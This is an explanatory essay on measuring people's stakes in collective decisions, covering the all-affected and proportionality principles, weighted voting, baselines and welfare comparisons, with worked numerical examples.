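# Measuring a Person's Stakes in a Collective Decision

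## What it means to have a stake in a decision

In democratic theory, a person's stake in a collective decision is how much difference the decision can make to that person. Ordinary elections give each citizen one vote and foreigners usually none, regardless of their stakes. Many political philosophers accept this for national elections but think people should generally have more say over decisions that matter more to their lives. On this view, parents have a better claim to help run the local school than childless people at the other end of the country. Applying this view requires a way to compare how much a decision matters to different people. Philosophers and economists disagree about what to count. Some count how well a person's life goes (welfare), others a list of interests such as health or housing, and others the person's ability to choose and carry out a plan of life (autonomy).

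### Size, direction, feeling and power

Suppose a group has to choose between two options, x and y. Let I(x) stand for how well a given person fares under x, on whichever measure one prefers, and I(y) for how well the same person fares under y. The person's stake is the gap between the two with the sign dropped:

stake = |I(x) − I(y)|

The sign gives the direction of the stake, meaning which option the person favours, and is separate from the stake's size. If a cap on rents would cost a landlord 500 dollars a month and save a tenant 500 dollars a month, their stakes in money are the same size but have opposite directions. Their stakes in welfare may well differ in size, since 500 dollars probably matters more to the tenant. The computer scientists and mathematicians who study voting rules also distinguish size from direction. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can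 Ward Off Bad Candidates*, treat a voter who gets 0 from the first option and 1 from the second as having the same stake as a voter who gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second.

Having a stake in a decision is different from feeling strongly about it. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) deny that strong feelings about an issue are enough to earn someone extra power over it. Someone in Lisbon may be furious about a new tower in Chicago and lose nothing by it, while someone in Chicago may be indifferent to a change in the water supply that will damage their kidneys. But feelings may still have some bearing on a person's stake. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) would measure how much a decision affects a person by how many of the person's interests it touches, how far it touches each, and how important each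 is to the person. That importance partly reflects how the person feels, although settled importance differs from anger on polling day.

People can also have a large stake and no power over the outcome, or the reverse. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) suggests, as a starting point, that a person has some influence over a choice between A and B if, for at least one possible set of preferences in the group, the group picks A if and only if that person prefers A. Having a vote does not guarantee such influence. In an example from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, one voter with a single vote faces three voters with two votes each. At least two of those three must agree on A or B, and together they hold at least four of the seven votes, so the single vote never changes the outcome.

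### Who should have a say, and how much

Under the all-affected principle, a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Emperor Justinian's Roman law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". They credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find but also listed its awkward results. Two neighbours might belong in the electorate for schools but not for zoning. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. Latin Americans might claim a vote in United States elections because those elections affect them.

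Arrhenius gives a case in the principle's favour. The United States government plans an atmospheric nuclear test. It can hold the test over Nevada, where the fallout will kill and injure some Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. It lets its own citizens decide by referendum, and they choose the border. If the proper electorate is the population of the state, this decision has no democratic flaw, and Arrhenius takes that implication to discredit this way of defining the electorate.

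Critics have other explanations for such cases. Fung and Gray report Anna Stilz's worry that giving affected outsiders a say can undermine a group's ability to govern itself by its own shared values. Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain as a non-citizen during the Brexit referendum, thinks she deserved some influence over it because she contributed to the country's cooperative arrangements. She does not think being affected was enough by itself. A practical objection is that the principle requires a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius answers that the principle can be an ideal for judging institutions without being a procedure for running them, much as a utilitarian can keep promises without calculating the happiness each one produces. This seems right, but it is less help to anyone who wants to allocate votes by stake, which requires a procedure.

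One way to divide power over a decision is to give an equal vote to everyone whose interests it affects beyond some threshold. Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead propose what this literature calls the proportionality principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." The principle also determines who can vote, since it gives power to everyone with a stake and to no one else. It covers personal freedom too, because where someone lives or what they believe is mostly a matter in which only that person has a stake, so all the power over it belongs to them. In elections, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would apply the principle to voting weights, the number of votes each person casts, without insisting on exact proportion. Tanasoca, in *Proportionality in its place*, considers leaving the count unchanged and having citizens weigh everyone's stakes before they vote,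 which, like weighted voting, requires someone to estimate the stakes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three grounds for the principle, the first of which is equal respect. They think the usual argument from equal respect to equal power works only because its defenders have in mind cases where everyone has about as much to gain or lose. When stakes are plainly unequal, equal power subjects the people with the most to lose to the will of people who hardly notice the result. They also reject John Stuart Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated, since in their view extra weight should depend on how the decision affects a person, not on how much that person knows.

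The argument from autonomy starts from the idea that people should make the decisions that concern only themselves. It extends this idea to shared decisions, holding that people with more at stake should have more control. Angell and Huseby, who rest their whole case on autonomy, illustrate it with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If everyone has an equal vote, all three proposals fail by two to one and nobody gets what they most need, but if votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass.

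The remaining reason to weight votes by stakes is that doing so leads to better outcomes. If everyone votes for the option that serves them best, the side with the larger total stake wins, so the group chooses the option that produces the larger sum of gains. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a theorem to this effect about weighted majority voting.

These grounds for proportionality do not all support the same measure of stakes. Someone who values it for its good outcomes will want stakes to track whatever makes an outcome good, while someone who values it for the sake of autonomy will want them to track control over one's life. Part of the later disagreement about measurement is therefore a disagreement about why proportionality matters.

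### A vote in which stakes are unequal

Flanigan and colleagues take their main example from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a city councillor proposed allowing taller buildings so that developers could add affordable homes. In a simplified version of the city with 100 residents, ten are renters whom rising rents may drive out of their homes, and each is 100 units better off if the plan passes. The other 90 are homeowners who worry about their property values, and each is 1 unit better off if the plan fails.

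| Group | Residents | Stake of each | Favours | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 10 | 100 | the plan | 10 | 1,000 |
| Owners | 90 | 1 | no plan | 90 | 90 |

The plan is worth 1,000 units to the city's residents and the alternative only 90, but the city rejects the plan by 90 to 10 when votes count equally. The plan passes if votes are weighted.

The city's estimates don't have to be exact. The weighted vote favors the plan as long as the city estimates a renter's stake at more than nine times an owner's, so the city would still decide correctly if it estimated 10 instead of 100. Flanigan and colleagues prove a more general result about how such errors affect distortion, which is the total welfare of the best option divided by the total welfare of the winner. If officials overestimate people's stakes by varying factors, none larger than δ, distortion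 grows by at most a factor of δ. With equal votes and no information about stakes, distortion has no upper limit, as one can see by replacing the renters' 100 with larger and larger numbers.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a minority with high stakes can win an equally weighted vote if enough of an indifferent majority abstains. In the Cambridge example, though, at least 81 of the 90 owners would have to abstain, which seems unlikely.

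The example puts renters and owners on one scale from the start, so it cannot show that a renter's home is worth a hundred times an owner's worry, or even ten times. Finding such a scale is the hard part of measuring stakes.

### When equal votes are proportional votes

The proportionality principle is compatible with ordinary elections. If everyone's stake is about the same, votes in proportion to stakes are equal, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it reasonable to suppose that citizens have comparable stakes in major national political decisions.

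In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011) describes a "common world" as one in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. People who live under one state tend to share such a world because their lives depend so much on the same laws, courts, schools and public services. Christiano argues that they therefore have roughly equal stakes in how the society develops overall, and that an equal vote is a just way to divide power among them. He offers this as a sufficient condition for equal votes and does not claim that it is necessary.

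*Global Democracy*, a textbook case study (Oxford University Press, 2019), requires that people have roughly equal stakes overall, across the whole combination of issues that a democracy decides. A renter may have far more at stake than an owner in the vote on tall buildings, and less in a later vote on property tax. These differences don't balance out between countries. World trade accounts for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the economy in some societies and for 60 to 70 per cent in others, so a global assembly on trade with equal votes would give equal power to people with very unequal stakes.

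It is debatable how far the argument applies within a state. Holder (2011), in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, observes that Christiano treats subjection to one state as the standard case of a common world. Christiano replies that common worlds have fuzzy edges, guesses that the definition fits 80 to 90 per cent of the population in many political societies, and accepts that an empire or a deeply divided federation may contain several common worlds. People whose interests are connected can also have unequal stakes. A family in public housing and a millionaire with a second passport may both depend on the state for nearly everything they care about while they live there, but only the millionaire can leave if the laws turn bad. Even where stakes balance out over many issues, a group that loses every vote gets no benefit from the balancing. Christiano regards such a persistent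 minority as a violation of equality serious enough to undercut a democracy's authority. The common world gives little reason to presume equal stakes in a one-off decision, or in one whose effects cross borders, so someone has to measure them.

### Why vote if the stakes are known?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish how much a decision affects someone, which is that person's stake, from which option the person prefers. A city may know that people without cars depend on its buses far more than drivers do, and still not know whether those people would prefer a faster line with fewer stops or a slower one with more. The city would still need a vote to find out, which is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes well enough to weight votes could skip the vote and announce the winner. Flanigan and colleagues add that a rough idea of how much a decision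 affects someone is much easier to get than that person's full preferences, especially when there are many options.

The reply works well for the buses but less well for Cambridge, where the facts that show the renters' large stake (their rising rents and the threat of losing their homes) also make it fairly obvious how they will vote. If only the outcome matters, a ballot would add little in such a case. Someone who cares about respect or autonomy can still insist on one, because they think taking part in the decision has a value that an official's correct guess cannot replace.

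Angell and Huseby describe how giving a voter extra weight can end up harming that voter. Suppose officials give a badly off voter extra weight to promote social justice, and the voter backs a candidate whose policies make the injustice worse. The voter is now even worse off, so receives still more weight next time and helps the same candidate win again. This is a problem for the argument that weighting votes by stakes leads to good outcomes, which depends on people voting for what actually serves them. It is much less of a problem for the argument from autonomy, since people who run their own lives are entitled to make some mistakes.

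### Four tests for a measure

A measure of stakes used to divide up votes has to be comparable between people, usable before the decision, hard to manipulate, and publicly defensible.

Measuring stakes requires, at a minimum, comparing them between people. Knowing that a renter wants to keep their home and an owner wants to keep their view is not enough. Someone must judge that the renter has more at stake, and roughly how much more. Only the ratios between stakes matter, because doubling everyone's stake does not change the result. Ballots alone cannot supply these ratios, because a voter who slightly prefers a plan and a voter whose home depends on it mark the same box.

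Officials must collect the facts and set the weights before anyone votes, when nobody yet knows what the winning option will do. Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find it very difficult to gather the necessary data, and that trying to do so might intrude on people's privacy.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once officials have set the weights, a weighted majority vote between two options is no easier to manipulate than an ordinary one, because each voter does best by voting sincerely. Voters are tempted to exaggerate earlier, while the weights are being set. If Cambridge asked residents to report their own stakes, and each owner wrote down 12 instead of 1, the plan would fail by 1,080 to 1,000, and the renters would then have reason to inflate theirs too. Selling votes would make exaggeration expensive, but Flanigan and colleagues warn that a dollar means more to a poor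 voter than to a rich one, so poor voters would buy too few votes and appear to care less than they do. They suggest giving each voter a fixed budget of voting power to divide among several elections, which works well only if people's total stakes across those elections are about equal.

Even a good measure of stakes can be one that no government could justify to its citizens. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let voting power vary with competence only where officials can publicly defend how they measure it, as when they use age as a stand-in for children's competence. Stakes seem to need the same restriction. Flanigan and colleagues expect that for some decisions nobody will be able to make a publicly acceptable case for giving one group extra weight. Wealth is the obvious problem, because people with more property have more to lose from many decisions. Angell and Huseby answer that the money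 at stake is a poor guide to the strength of an interest, and that a small group of poor people who could lose a site central to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. But they admit that some rich people would have more total influence than some poor people because they have many interests. A government that adopted their scheme would have to explain this to those poor people.

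## The options and the baseline a stake is measured against

When a group has only two options, a person's stake is the difference between how well that person fares under one and under the other. With more options, there may be several ways to combine how the person fares under each into a single number. It may also be unclear which options count, or what situation to compare them with. Anyone who measures stakes has to settle these questions first, whether they measure welfare, interests or autonomy, because the answers can determine whether a person has a large stake or none.

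### More than two options

Suppose a town can build a clinic in the north, the centre or the south. Ana and Ben both live in the north. Ana can also get to the centre, so the three sites are worth (1, 1, 0) to her. Ben can't travel that far, so they are worth (1, 0, 0) to him. Flanigan and colleagues ask which of these two sets of values reflects higher stakes, and they define three formulas that each give a single number. The range is a person's best value minus their worst, the maximum is their best value, and the sum adds all their values. Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead use the two-option formula to calculate a separate stake for each pair of options.

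| Formula | Ana (1, 1, 0) | Ben (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 |
| Pair: north or centre | 0 | 1 |
| Pair: north or south | 1 | 1 |
| Pair: centre or south | 1 | 0 |

If we measure stakes by the sum, Ana's stake is twice Ben's, which seems wrong. She has more good options, but that doesn't make the decision matter more to her. The sum and the maximum also depend on where the scale starts. Someone who gets 10 from every site has nothing to gain or lose, but their maximum is 10 and their sum is 30. The range correctly gives this person a stake of 0.

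The range treats Ana and Ben alike, even though Ana would no longer have any reason to care where the clinic goes if the south dropped out, while Ben would care as much as before. This is roughly why Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes pair by pair. They think it would be strange to say that someone has a medium stake in the choice among A, B and C if that person has a great deal at stake between A and B but is almost indifferent between B and C. A medium figure would be too low for the comparison of A with B and too high for that of B with C.

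A proof by Flanigan and colleagues, applied here to the clinic, shows how much one stake per person can leave out. The town has 100 residents, half in the north and half in the south, and all of them rank the nearest site first, the centre second and the far site last. If everyone can reach the centre, as Ana can, the central site is worth 100 to the town and each of the others is worth 50. If nobody can, as with Ben, the central site is worth nothing and the others are still worth 50 each. In both cases the rankings are the same and all residents have equal stakes, whichever of the three formulas the town uses. So a voting rule that uses only rankings and one stake per person, and doesn't draw lots, has to pick the same site in both. Picking the centre risks building a clinic that nobody can use, while picking the north or the south risks giving up half the possible benefit.

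Pairwise stakes distinguish the two cases. If everyone can reach the centre, only the southerners have a stake in the choice between the north and the centre, and they favour the centre. If nobody can reach it, only the northerners have a stake, and they favour the north. The better site wins in both cases. Pairwise stakes require much more measuring, however, since ten sites would make 45 pairs. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, whose theorem about weighted voting relies on pairwise stakes, admit that splitting a decision into pairs may be difficult or tedious.

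### Four baselines

All these formulas work from the options alone. Another approach is to compare each option with a baseline. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, holds that a person has a stake in a decision if at least one option would promote or frustrate that person's interests relative to the status quo.

The two approaches can disagree when the status quo isn't on the ballot. Suppose a city is choosing between two routes for a motorway, and both would require demolishing the same house. Compared with the status quo, the owner would lose a home. But the range of the owner's values is zero, because the loss is the same under both routes. If the city gave the owner extra votes, the owner would have no reason to cast them for one route over the other. Those votes would have been useful in the earlier decision about whether to build a motorway.

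Angell discusses a harder case that a reviewer raised, in which a minority is so small that both major parties ignore it, and its members will fare exactly as they do now whichever party wins. On the status quo baseline they have no stake in the election, so the proportionality principle gives them no votes. This looks perverse, because the minority would lose its votes for being ignored.

Angell replies that such cases are probably rare, and that the minority has a stake as long as some minor party on the ballot would attend to its interests, even if that party has no realistic chance of winning. This follows from Angell's definition, since the minor party adds an option under which the minority would be better off than it is now. But a group's voting weight then depends on whether anyone has registered a party on its behalf. A fringe party that proposed to expel the minority would also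 give it a stake, which would probably be larger.

Angell's other reply is to change the baseline. One alternative, taken from Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), is to consider every possible option. Goodin actually keeps the status quo as the baseline and widens the set of options compared with it, but the effect on the minority is the same. Suppose its members are at 5 now, would be at 5 under either party, and would be at 9 under a government that took them seriously. Once that government counts as an option, their stake is at least 4.

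Another possible baseline is what people are morally entitled to. Angell credits this baseline to Miklosi (2012), *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*. That paper argues that in some cases where people are affected without having a say, the wrong is due to inequality, and their exclusion adds nothing to the explanation. If justice entitles members of the minority to 9, they fall short by 4 under either party, so they have a stake even if both parties ignore them completely.

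The entitlement baseline can also shrink stakes. If only shortfalls from what people are entitled to count, a slave-owner has no stake in the abolition of slavery, whereas on the status quo baseline the owner's loss counts in full. Many people would find that result attractive, but officials would need a theory of justice before they could allocate any votes, and voters may disagree about justice more than about anything else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this dependence. They think that if stakes are defined without a theory of justice, giving people power in proportion to their stakes will sometimes make society less just. They note that Arrhenius takes the opposite view.

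In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, Christiano (2024) uses a different baseline for bargaining, the no-agreement point, which is how each party would fare without a deal. This gives a fixed point to measure from because, unlike each party's gain from a deal, it doesn't depend on the terms they are bargaining over.

On this baseline, poverty raises a person's stake. A worker with no savings needs the job badly, while an employer who can easily hire someone else hardly needs that worker. The worker therefore has the larger stake and, by the proportionality principle, a claim to more say over the terms. In practice the employer usually has more say, because the party that can more easily walk away has more bargaining power. Christiano calls this a fundamental puzzle about free exchange and traces it to Marx.

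Some of the remedies he discusses change people's stakes. Unemployment insurance makes turning a job down less disastrous, so it lowers the worker's stake even if the job and the wage stay the same. A union raises the employer's stake because the employer has to deal with many workers at once. A smaller stake can therefore be good for the person who has it. The insured worker has a weaker claim to extra power, but that doesn't mean the insurance has made the worker worse off.

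The no-agreement point differs from the status quo whenever things will change if nobody acts. Christiano thinks the average Bangladeshi has far more at stake in climate negotiations than the average American over the short to medium run, because of how much a failure to agree would hurt Bangladesh. A treaty that kept Bangladesh's coast exactly as it is today would make no difference compared with the status quo, but it might save millions of homes compared with no agreement.

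How much the ignored minority has at stake depends on what "no agreement" means in an election. Christiano says that for a whole system of exchange, no agreement essentially means life outside society. If the same goes for a political system, the minority has about as much at stake as anyone else. That is a good reason to give its members a vote in general, but it gives them no reason to prefer one major party to the other. When Christiano turns to democratic decisions, he drops the no-agreement point and defines stakes by the range of interests that plausible outcomes of the process would affect. This seems the most promising treatment of the case, because better policies for the minority may well be a plausible outcome of democratic politics over time, even if neither party offers them this year.

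### Does everyone have a stake in everything?

If every possible option counts, it is hard to know where to stop. Suppose a village council has 10,000 dollars to spend on either benches or a playground. If those are the only options, hardly anyone outside the village has a stake. But the council could also have spent the money on mosquito nets for families in another country, and if that option counts, those families have a stake too. Lagerspetz (2015) argues in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so everyone in the world seems to have a potential interest in every decision.

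In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin accepts that, at least in principle, nearly every person alive should get to vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. His argument starts with the agenda. Before the village can vote on benches and playgrounds, someone has to decide that these are the proposals. That decision affects everyone who would have been affected by any proposal that could have been chosen. Since almost anything could have been proposed, almost everyone should have had a say in choosing the proposals.

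Goodin treats a world electorate as an ideal and agrees that nobody could create one. He thinks the only other consistent course is to restrict an electorate's power to matters in which its own members have direct interests. As a workable substitute, he suggests international law that compensates people for the effects of decisions in which they had no vote.

Critics have treated Goodin's conclusion as a reason to reject its premises. Lagerspetz adds that the conclusion defeats the purpose of the all-affected principle, which people adopted to decide where to draw the boundaries of an electorate. If the ideal electorate is everyone, the principle doesn't determine which smaller electorate is next best. A national vote on the village's benches would include more of humanity than a village vote, but it isn't obviously closer to the ideal, and we would need a measure of closeness to tell.

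Degrees of stake might seem to answer both objections. If votes are proportional to stakes, as Angell and Huseby propose, letting everyone vote is harmless as long as distant people have tiny stakes, since their votes would then carry little weight. If stakes are numbers, one could also measure closeness by the share of the total stake that the members of each possible electorate hold.

This works if the options are benches and a playground, but not if every possible option counts, because distant people's stakes are then no longer tiny. A child whose life the nets would save has far more at stake in the 10,000 dollars than any villager, so a vote weighted by stakes would let families abroad decide. A government with nuclear weapons could in principle kill almost anyone, so almost everyone alive would have their whole life at stake in what it puts on its agenda, and proportional votes would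 be roughly equal votes for all of humanity. Measuring degrees of stake makes Goodin's conclusion more extreme here, unless one also discounts very unlikely options or excludes some of them.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, excludes some of them by defining the electorate as everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. If we apply this test to the village, and the law reserves the 10,000 dollars for local parks, the child abroad has no stake in how the council spends it. This is much closer to how people ordinarily think about stakes. But a legislature chose to reserve the money for parks and could have allocated it to foreign aid instead. The child does have a stake in that earlier decision, so the restriction only moves the problem to the legislature.

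Measuring stakes between pairs of options gives a similar result. The child has no stake in the choice between benches and a playground, but has an enormous stake in the choice between a playground and nets, which nobody is voting on. This reduces Goodin's argument to a question about which pairs should come to a vote.

### Who sets the options

A person's stake depends on which options are on the ballot, so whoever writes the ballot also sets the stakes. In the Cambridge example, votes weighted by stake let ten renters outvote 90 owners on whether to allow taller buildings with affordable homes. If the council instead asked residents to choose between two heights of luxury tower, neither with homes the renters could afford, the renters' stakes would fall to almost nothing, and so would the weight of their votes. They would be better off with one vote each, which they could trade for support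 on another issue. Brighouse and Fleurbaey claim only that a weighted vote can guarantee the best outcome among the options "which are submitted to the electorate".

Adding options can distort a vote too. If the town measures stakes by the range, someone who wants to give a neighbourhood more weight can add a proposal to demolish it. The proposal has no chance of passing, but it increases the residents' weight in the choice among the other options. Pairwise stakes prevent this because the gap between two options doesn't depend on what else is on the list. They don't help the renters, who need an option that isn't on the list.

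At some point a rule, rather than another vote, has to determine which options people may vote on. People could vote on the agenda, with weights that reflect their stakes in it, but those stakes depend on which agendas are available, and someone has to choose those as well.

Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, gives a reason to use a moral rule to decide which options count, because some options should not be allowed. A robber who demands "Your money or your life" leaves the choice to the victim, but nobody thinks this enhances the victim's autonomy. The victim has an enormous stake in the choice between those two options and all the power to make it, as the proportionality principle recommends, but the set of options is wrong. Carens makes a similar point about temporary migrant workers, who might agree to give up important legal rights to improve their chances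 of admission. He argues that giving them a say in the terms wouldn't make those terms acceptable, because desperate people will agree to almost anything.

Sometimes the problem is that the law has already taken an option away. Philosophers often cite Robert Nozick's example of a woman whom four men want to marry. Her decision will affect all four deeply, yet only she has a right to make it. Carens agrees, but points out that Nozick was writing in the early 1970s, when the law didn't let her marry a woman. If she would have wanted to marry a woman, legislators had made the most important decision about her marriage before any of the men proposed.

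## Welfare measures

A welfare measure defines a person's stake as the difference the options make to how well that person's life goes. The size of the stake depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. Some think it is the quality of a person's experiences, and some think it is getting what one wants. Others think certain goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, make anyone's life better, whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

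Suppose a town is deciding whether to keep its library or sell the building. Dora, who moved abroad years ago, wants the library to stay open, but she will never find out what happens to it. Emil is eight and hates reading, but his school takes him to the library every week, and he would become a good reader if it stayed open.

| Well-being consists of | Dora's stake | Emil's stake |
|---|---|---|
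| Good experiences | none | small, probably for selling at first |
| Satisfied preferences | some, for keeping | small, for selling |
| Objective goods | none | large, for keeping |

The theory of well-being can determine whether a person has a stake, how large it is, and which side it is on. If well-being depends on satisfied preferences, anyone in the world with a preference about the library has a stake in it. Counting only preferences about a person's own life could avoid this, but Dora may think of the library as part of hers.

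### Weighted votes and total welfare

The main argument for measuring stakes by welfare is that weighted votes then favour the option with the most total welfare. The theorem by Brighouse and Fleurbaey makes this precise. As before, I(x) is how well a given person fares under option x. Let f be some function that rises as welfare rises, which for now can simply leave welfare as it is. In a vote between x and y, each person's voting weight is

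weight = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

According to the theorem, if people always vote for the option that is better for them, weighted majority voting ranks the options by the sum of everyone's f(I).

To prove it, suppose x beats y, so the people who do better under x have more total weight than the people who do better under y. Each supporter of x has weight f(I(x)) − f(I(y)), and each supporter of y has weight f(I(y)) − f(I(x)). Subtracting the second total from the first gives the sum of f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) over everyone, since anyone who fares equally well under both adds zero. This sum is positive, so the total of f(I) is greater under x than under y. The same steps work in reverse, so the option with the greater total always wins.

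Here is an example with three people, three options, and an f that leaves welfare as it is.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Karim | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 12 | 4 |

| Vote between | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins, 2 to 1 | B wins, 3 to 2 |
| B and C | B wins, 2 to 1 | B wins, 10 to 2 |
| A and C | C wins, 2 to 1 | A wins, 10 to 3 |

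With equal votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a cycle known as the Condorcet paradox. Weighted votes put B first, then A, then C. The margin of each weighted vote equals the difference between the two options' sums, so weighted votes always rank the options by their sums and can't produce a cycle. Brighouse and Fleurbaey blame such cycles on majorities with little at stake overruling minorities with more at stake. In this example, C beats A with equal votes because Jonas and Karim outvote Ida, although they gain 3 between them and she loses 10.

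The theorem assumes that people vote for their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think it matters much if some people vote for the common good instead, because on the whole this will add to the majority for the better options. It does if Ida switches from A to B because B is better for the group, and B then wins by 4 to 1. But if Ida generously votes for C over A because the other two prefer it, C wins by 13 to 0, even though it has by far the lowest sum. A voter with a large stake who ignores their own interests can do more damage under this system than under equal votes.

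### Priority to the worse off

Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a concave f, one that rises more slowly the better off a person already is. Suppose a rich woman's welfare would be 121 under x and 100 under y, while a poor man's would be 4 under x and 16 under y. Her stake in welfare is 21 and his is 12, so x wins. But if f is the square root, her weight is 11 − 10 = 1 and his is 4 − 2 = 2, so y wins. This reflects prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. A more sharply curved f gives more priority to the worse off, up to any finite degree.

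The extra weight in f applies to welfare itself, so it is separate from the familiar idea that a dollar buys more welfare for the poor.

A concave function can also change voting weights for a reason unrelated to priority. In *Optimal Apportionment*, Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) consider one large country that votes with several small ones and has more than half the total population. If votes are proportional to population, the large country always wins, and a small country wins only when it agrees with the large one. Suppose there are three small countries and each country is equally likely to favour either side. If the large country has two votes and each small one has one, the large country wins seven times out of eight instead of always, and each small country wins five times out of eight instead of four out of eight. This can increase total welfare if a win matters less to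 people who already win nearly every time. Someone who gives no priority to the worse off could accept this concave function, because it describes how much people benefit from winning.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that giving the poor more votes may seem odd, but reply that tying votes to wealth is an old idea. Past voting systems excluded people without property partly on the view that only taxpayers were concerned with political decisions. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't say that unequal societies should now do the reverse.

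Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal. They read it as defining a person's stake as the gap between how well off the person is now and how well off they would be in a just society. On that reading, the proposal would have absurd results. Suppose A's plans in life depend heavily on a decision, but A is exactly as well off as justice requires. The decision hardly affects B, who is slightly worse off than justice requires. B would then have the larger stake. And if A and B were equally well off relative to what justice requires, they would have equal stakes, no matter how differently the decision affected them.

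The formula doesn't have these results, because it compares a person's welfare under one option with their welfare under the other. Suppose the decision would leave A at 100 or 64, and B at 50 or 49. With square roots, A's weight is 2 and B's is about 0.07. If the decision made no difference to B, B's weight would be zero, however unjust B's situation was. Angell and Huseby do quote Brighouse and Fleurbaey's statement that stakes depend on "the impact of decisions on individual advantage", but an impact is the difference a decision makes, not a person's distance from justice.

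A weaker version of their objection still seems right. If f curves sharply enough, a trivial benefit to someone very badly off counts for more than a large benefit to someone better off. With f(I) = −1/I, a person who could rise from 1 to 1.1 has about nine times the weight of a person who could rise from 50 to 100. Yet the decision affects the worse-off person less, though there may be moral reasons to give that person more votes. Angell and Huseby are right to separate how much a decision affects someone from how many votes that person should get. But they also give some priority to people who have less, since they think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it.

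Angell and Huseby also object that citizens should settle their disagreements about justice democratically, whereas officials who build one theory into the weights settle them before anyone votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could limit their proposal to societies that agree about justice, but Angell and Huseby think such a society would have little left to vote on. However, the objection applies to leaving welfare unadjusted as well as to priority, because many people reject the assumption that a unit of welfare is equally important whoever gets it. Angell and Huseby themselves assume that offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, shouldn't earn any votes, and citizens also disagree about which interests are offensive.

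### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Ida's 10 and Jonas's 3 can't be compared unless they are on the same scale. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known argument that no scientific test could establish such a scale. He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, that moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction because people value extra income less the more they have. Robbins accepted that each person can rank uses of their own income, but denied that anyone could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

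If we disagree about whether a man prefers n to m, we can ask him, or offer him the choice and watch what he does. But if we disagree about how the satisfaction he gets from £1,000 a year compares with what his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, because each may claim to get more. Robbins imagines someone from another civilisation who says that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as an inferior caste, and we couldn't prove him wrong even if we found the claim hateful.

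Robbins thought we make such comparisons all the time, and that convenience or our ultimate values can justify them even though science can't. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender. This seems right for voting weights, because officials need a comparison they can defend to citizens, and citizens may accept one that rests partly on a value judgement.

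They still need some way to choose the numbers. Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, distinguishes two worries about comparing people. One is that it requires getting into their minds, and the other is that the evidence about each person fits many sets of numbers. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, explains why even excellent evidence about people's choices doesn't remove the second worry. Suppose we know every choice Karim would make, including choices between gambles. His values for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 2, so he is indifferent between getting A for certain and tossing a coin to decide between B and C. If we multiply his values by ten, they still fit this and every other choice he would make, so we can't learn from his choices which set of numbers is right. But with the larger numbers, the sums for A, B and C become 20, 12 and 22,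 and C moves from last place to first.

List also distinguishes comparing levels from comparing units. We compare levels to find out whether Ida is better off than Jonas, and units to find out whether she would gain more than he would from the same change. Simple welfare weights require only unit comparisons, since adding 1,000 to all of Karim's values would not change his weight in any vote. Giving priority to the worse off also requires level comparisons, because we have to know who is worse off.

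The economist John Harsanyi, whom List quotes, replies to the sceptics that good scientists don't assume differences without a reason. If two people have the same preferences and react in the same way as far as anyone can observe, he calls a hidden difference in how much they enjoy things "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". A sceptic can answer that we have no scientific reason to assume they are the same either. Harsanyi's reply also helps most when people are alike, but people with very different stakes often live very different lives.

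Harsanyi also assumed that people could imagine themselves in each other's positions and would all rank those positions the same way. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, instead bases comparisons on a spectator's sympathy, or care for the person whose life they are judging. He expects sympathetic spectators to disagree. Expecting disagreement is more realistic, but officials who used his approach to set voting weights would have to combine several spectators' estimates of the same stake.

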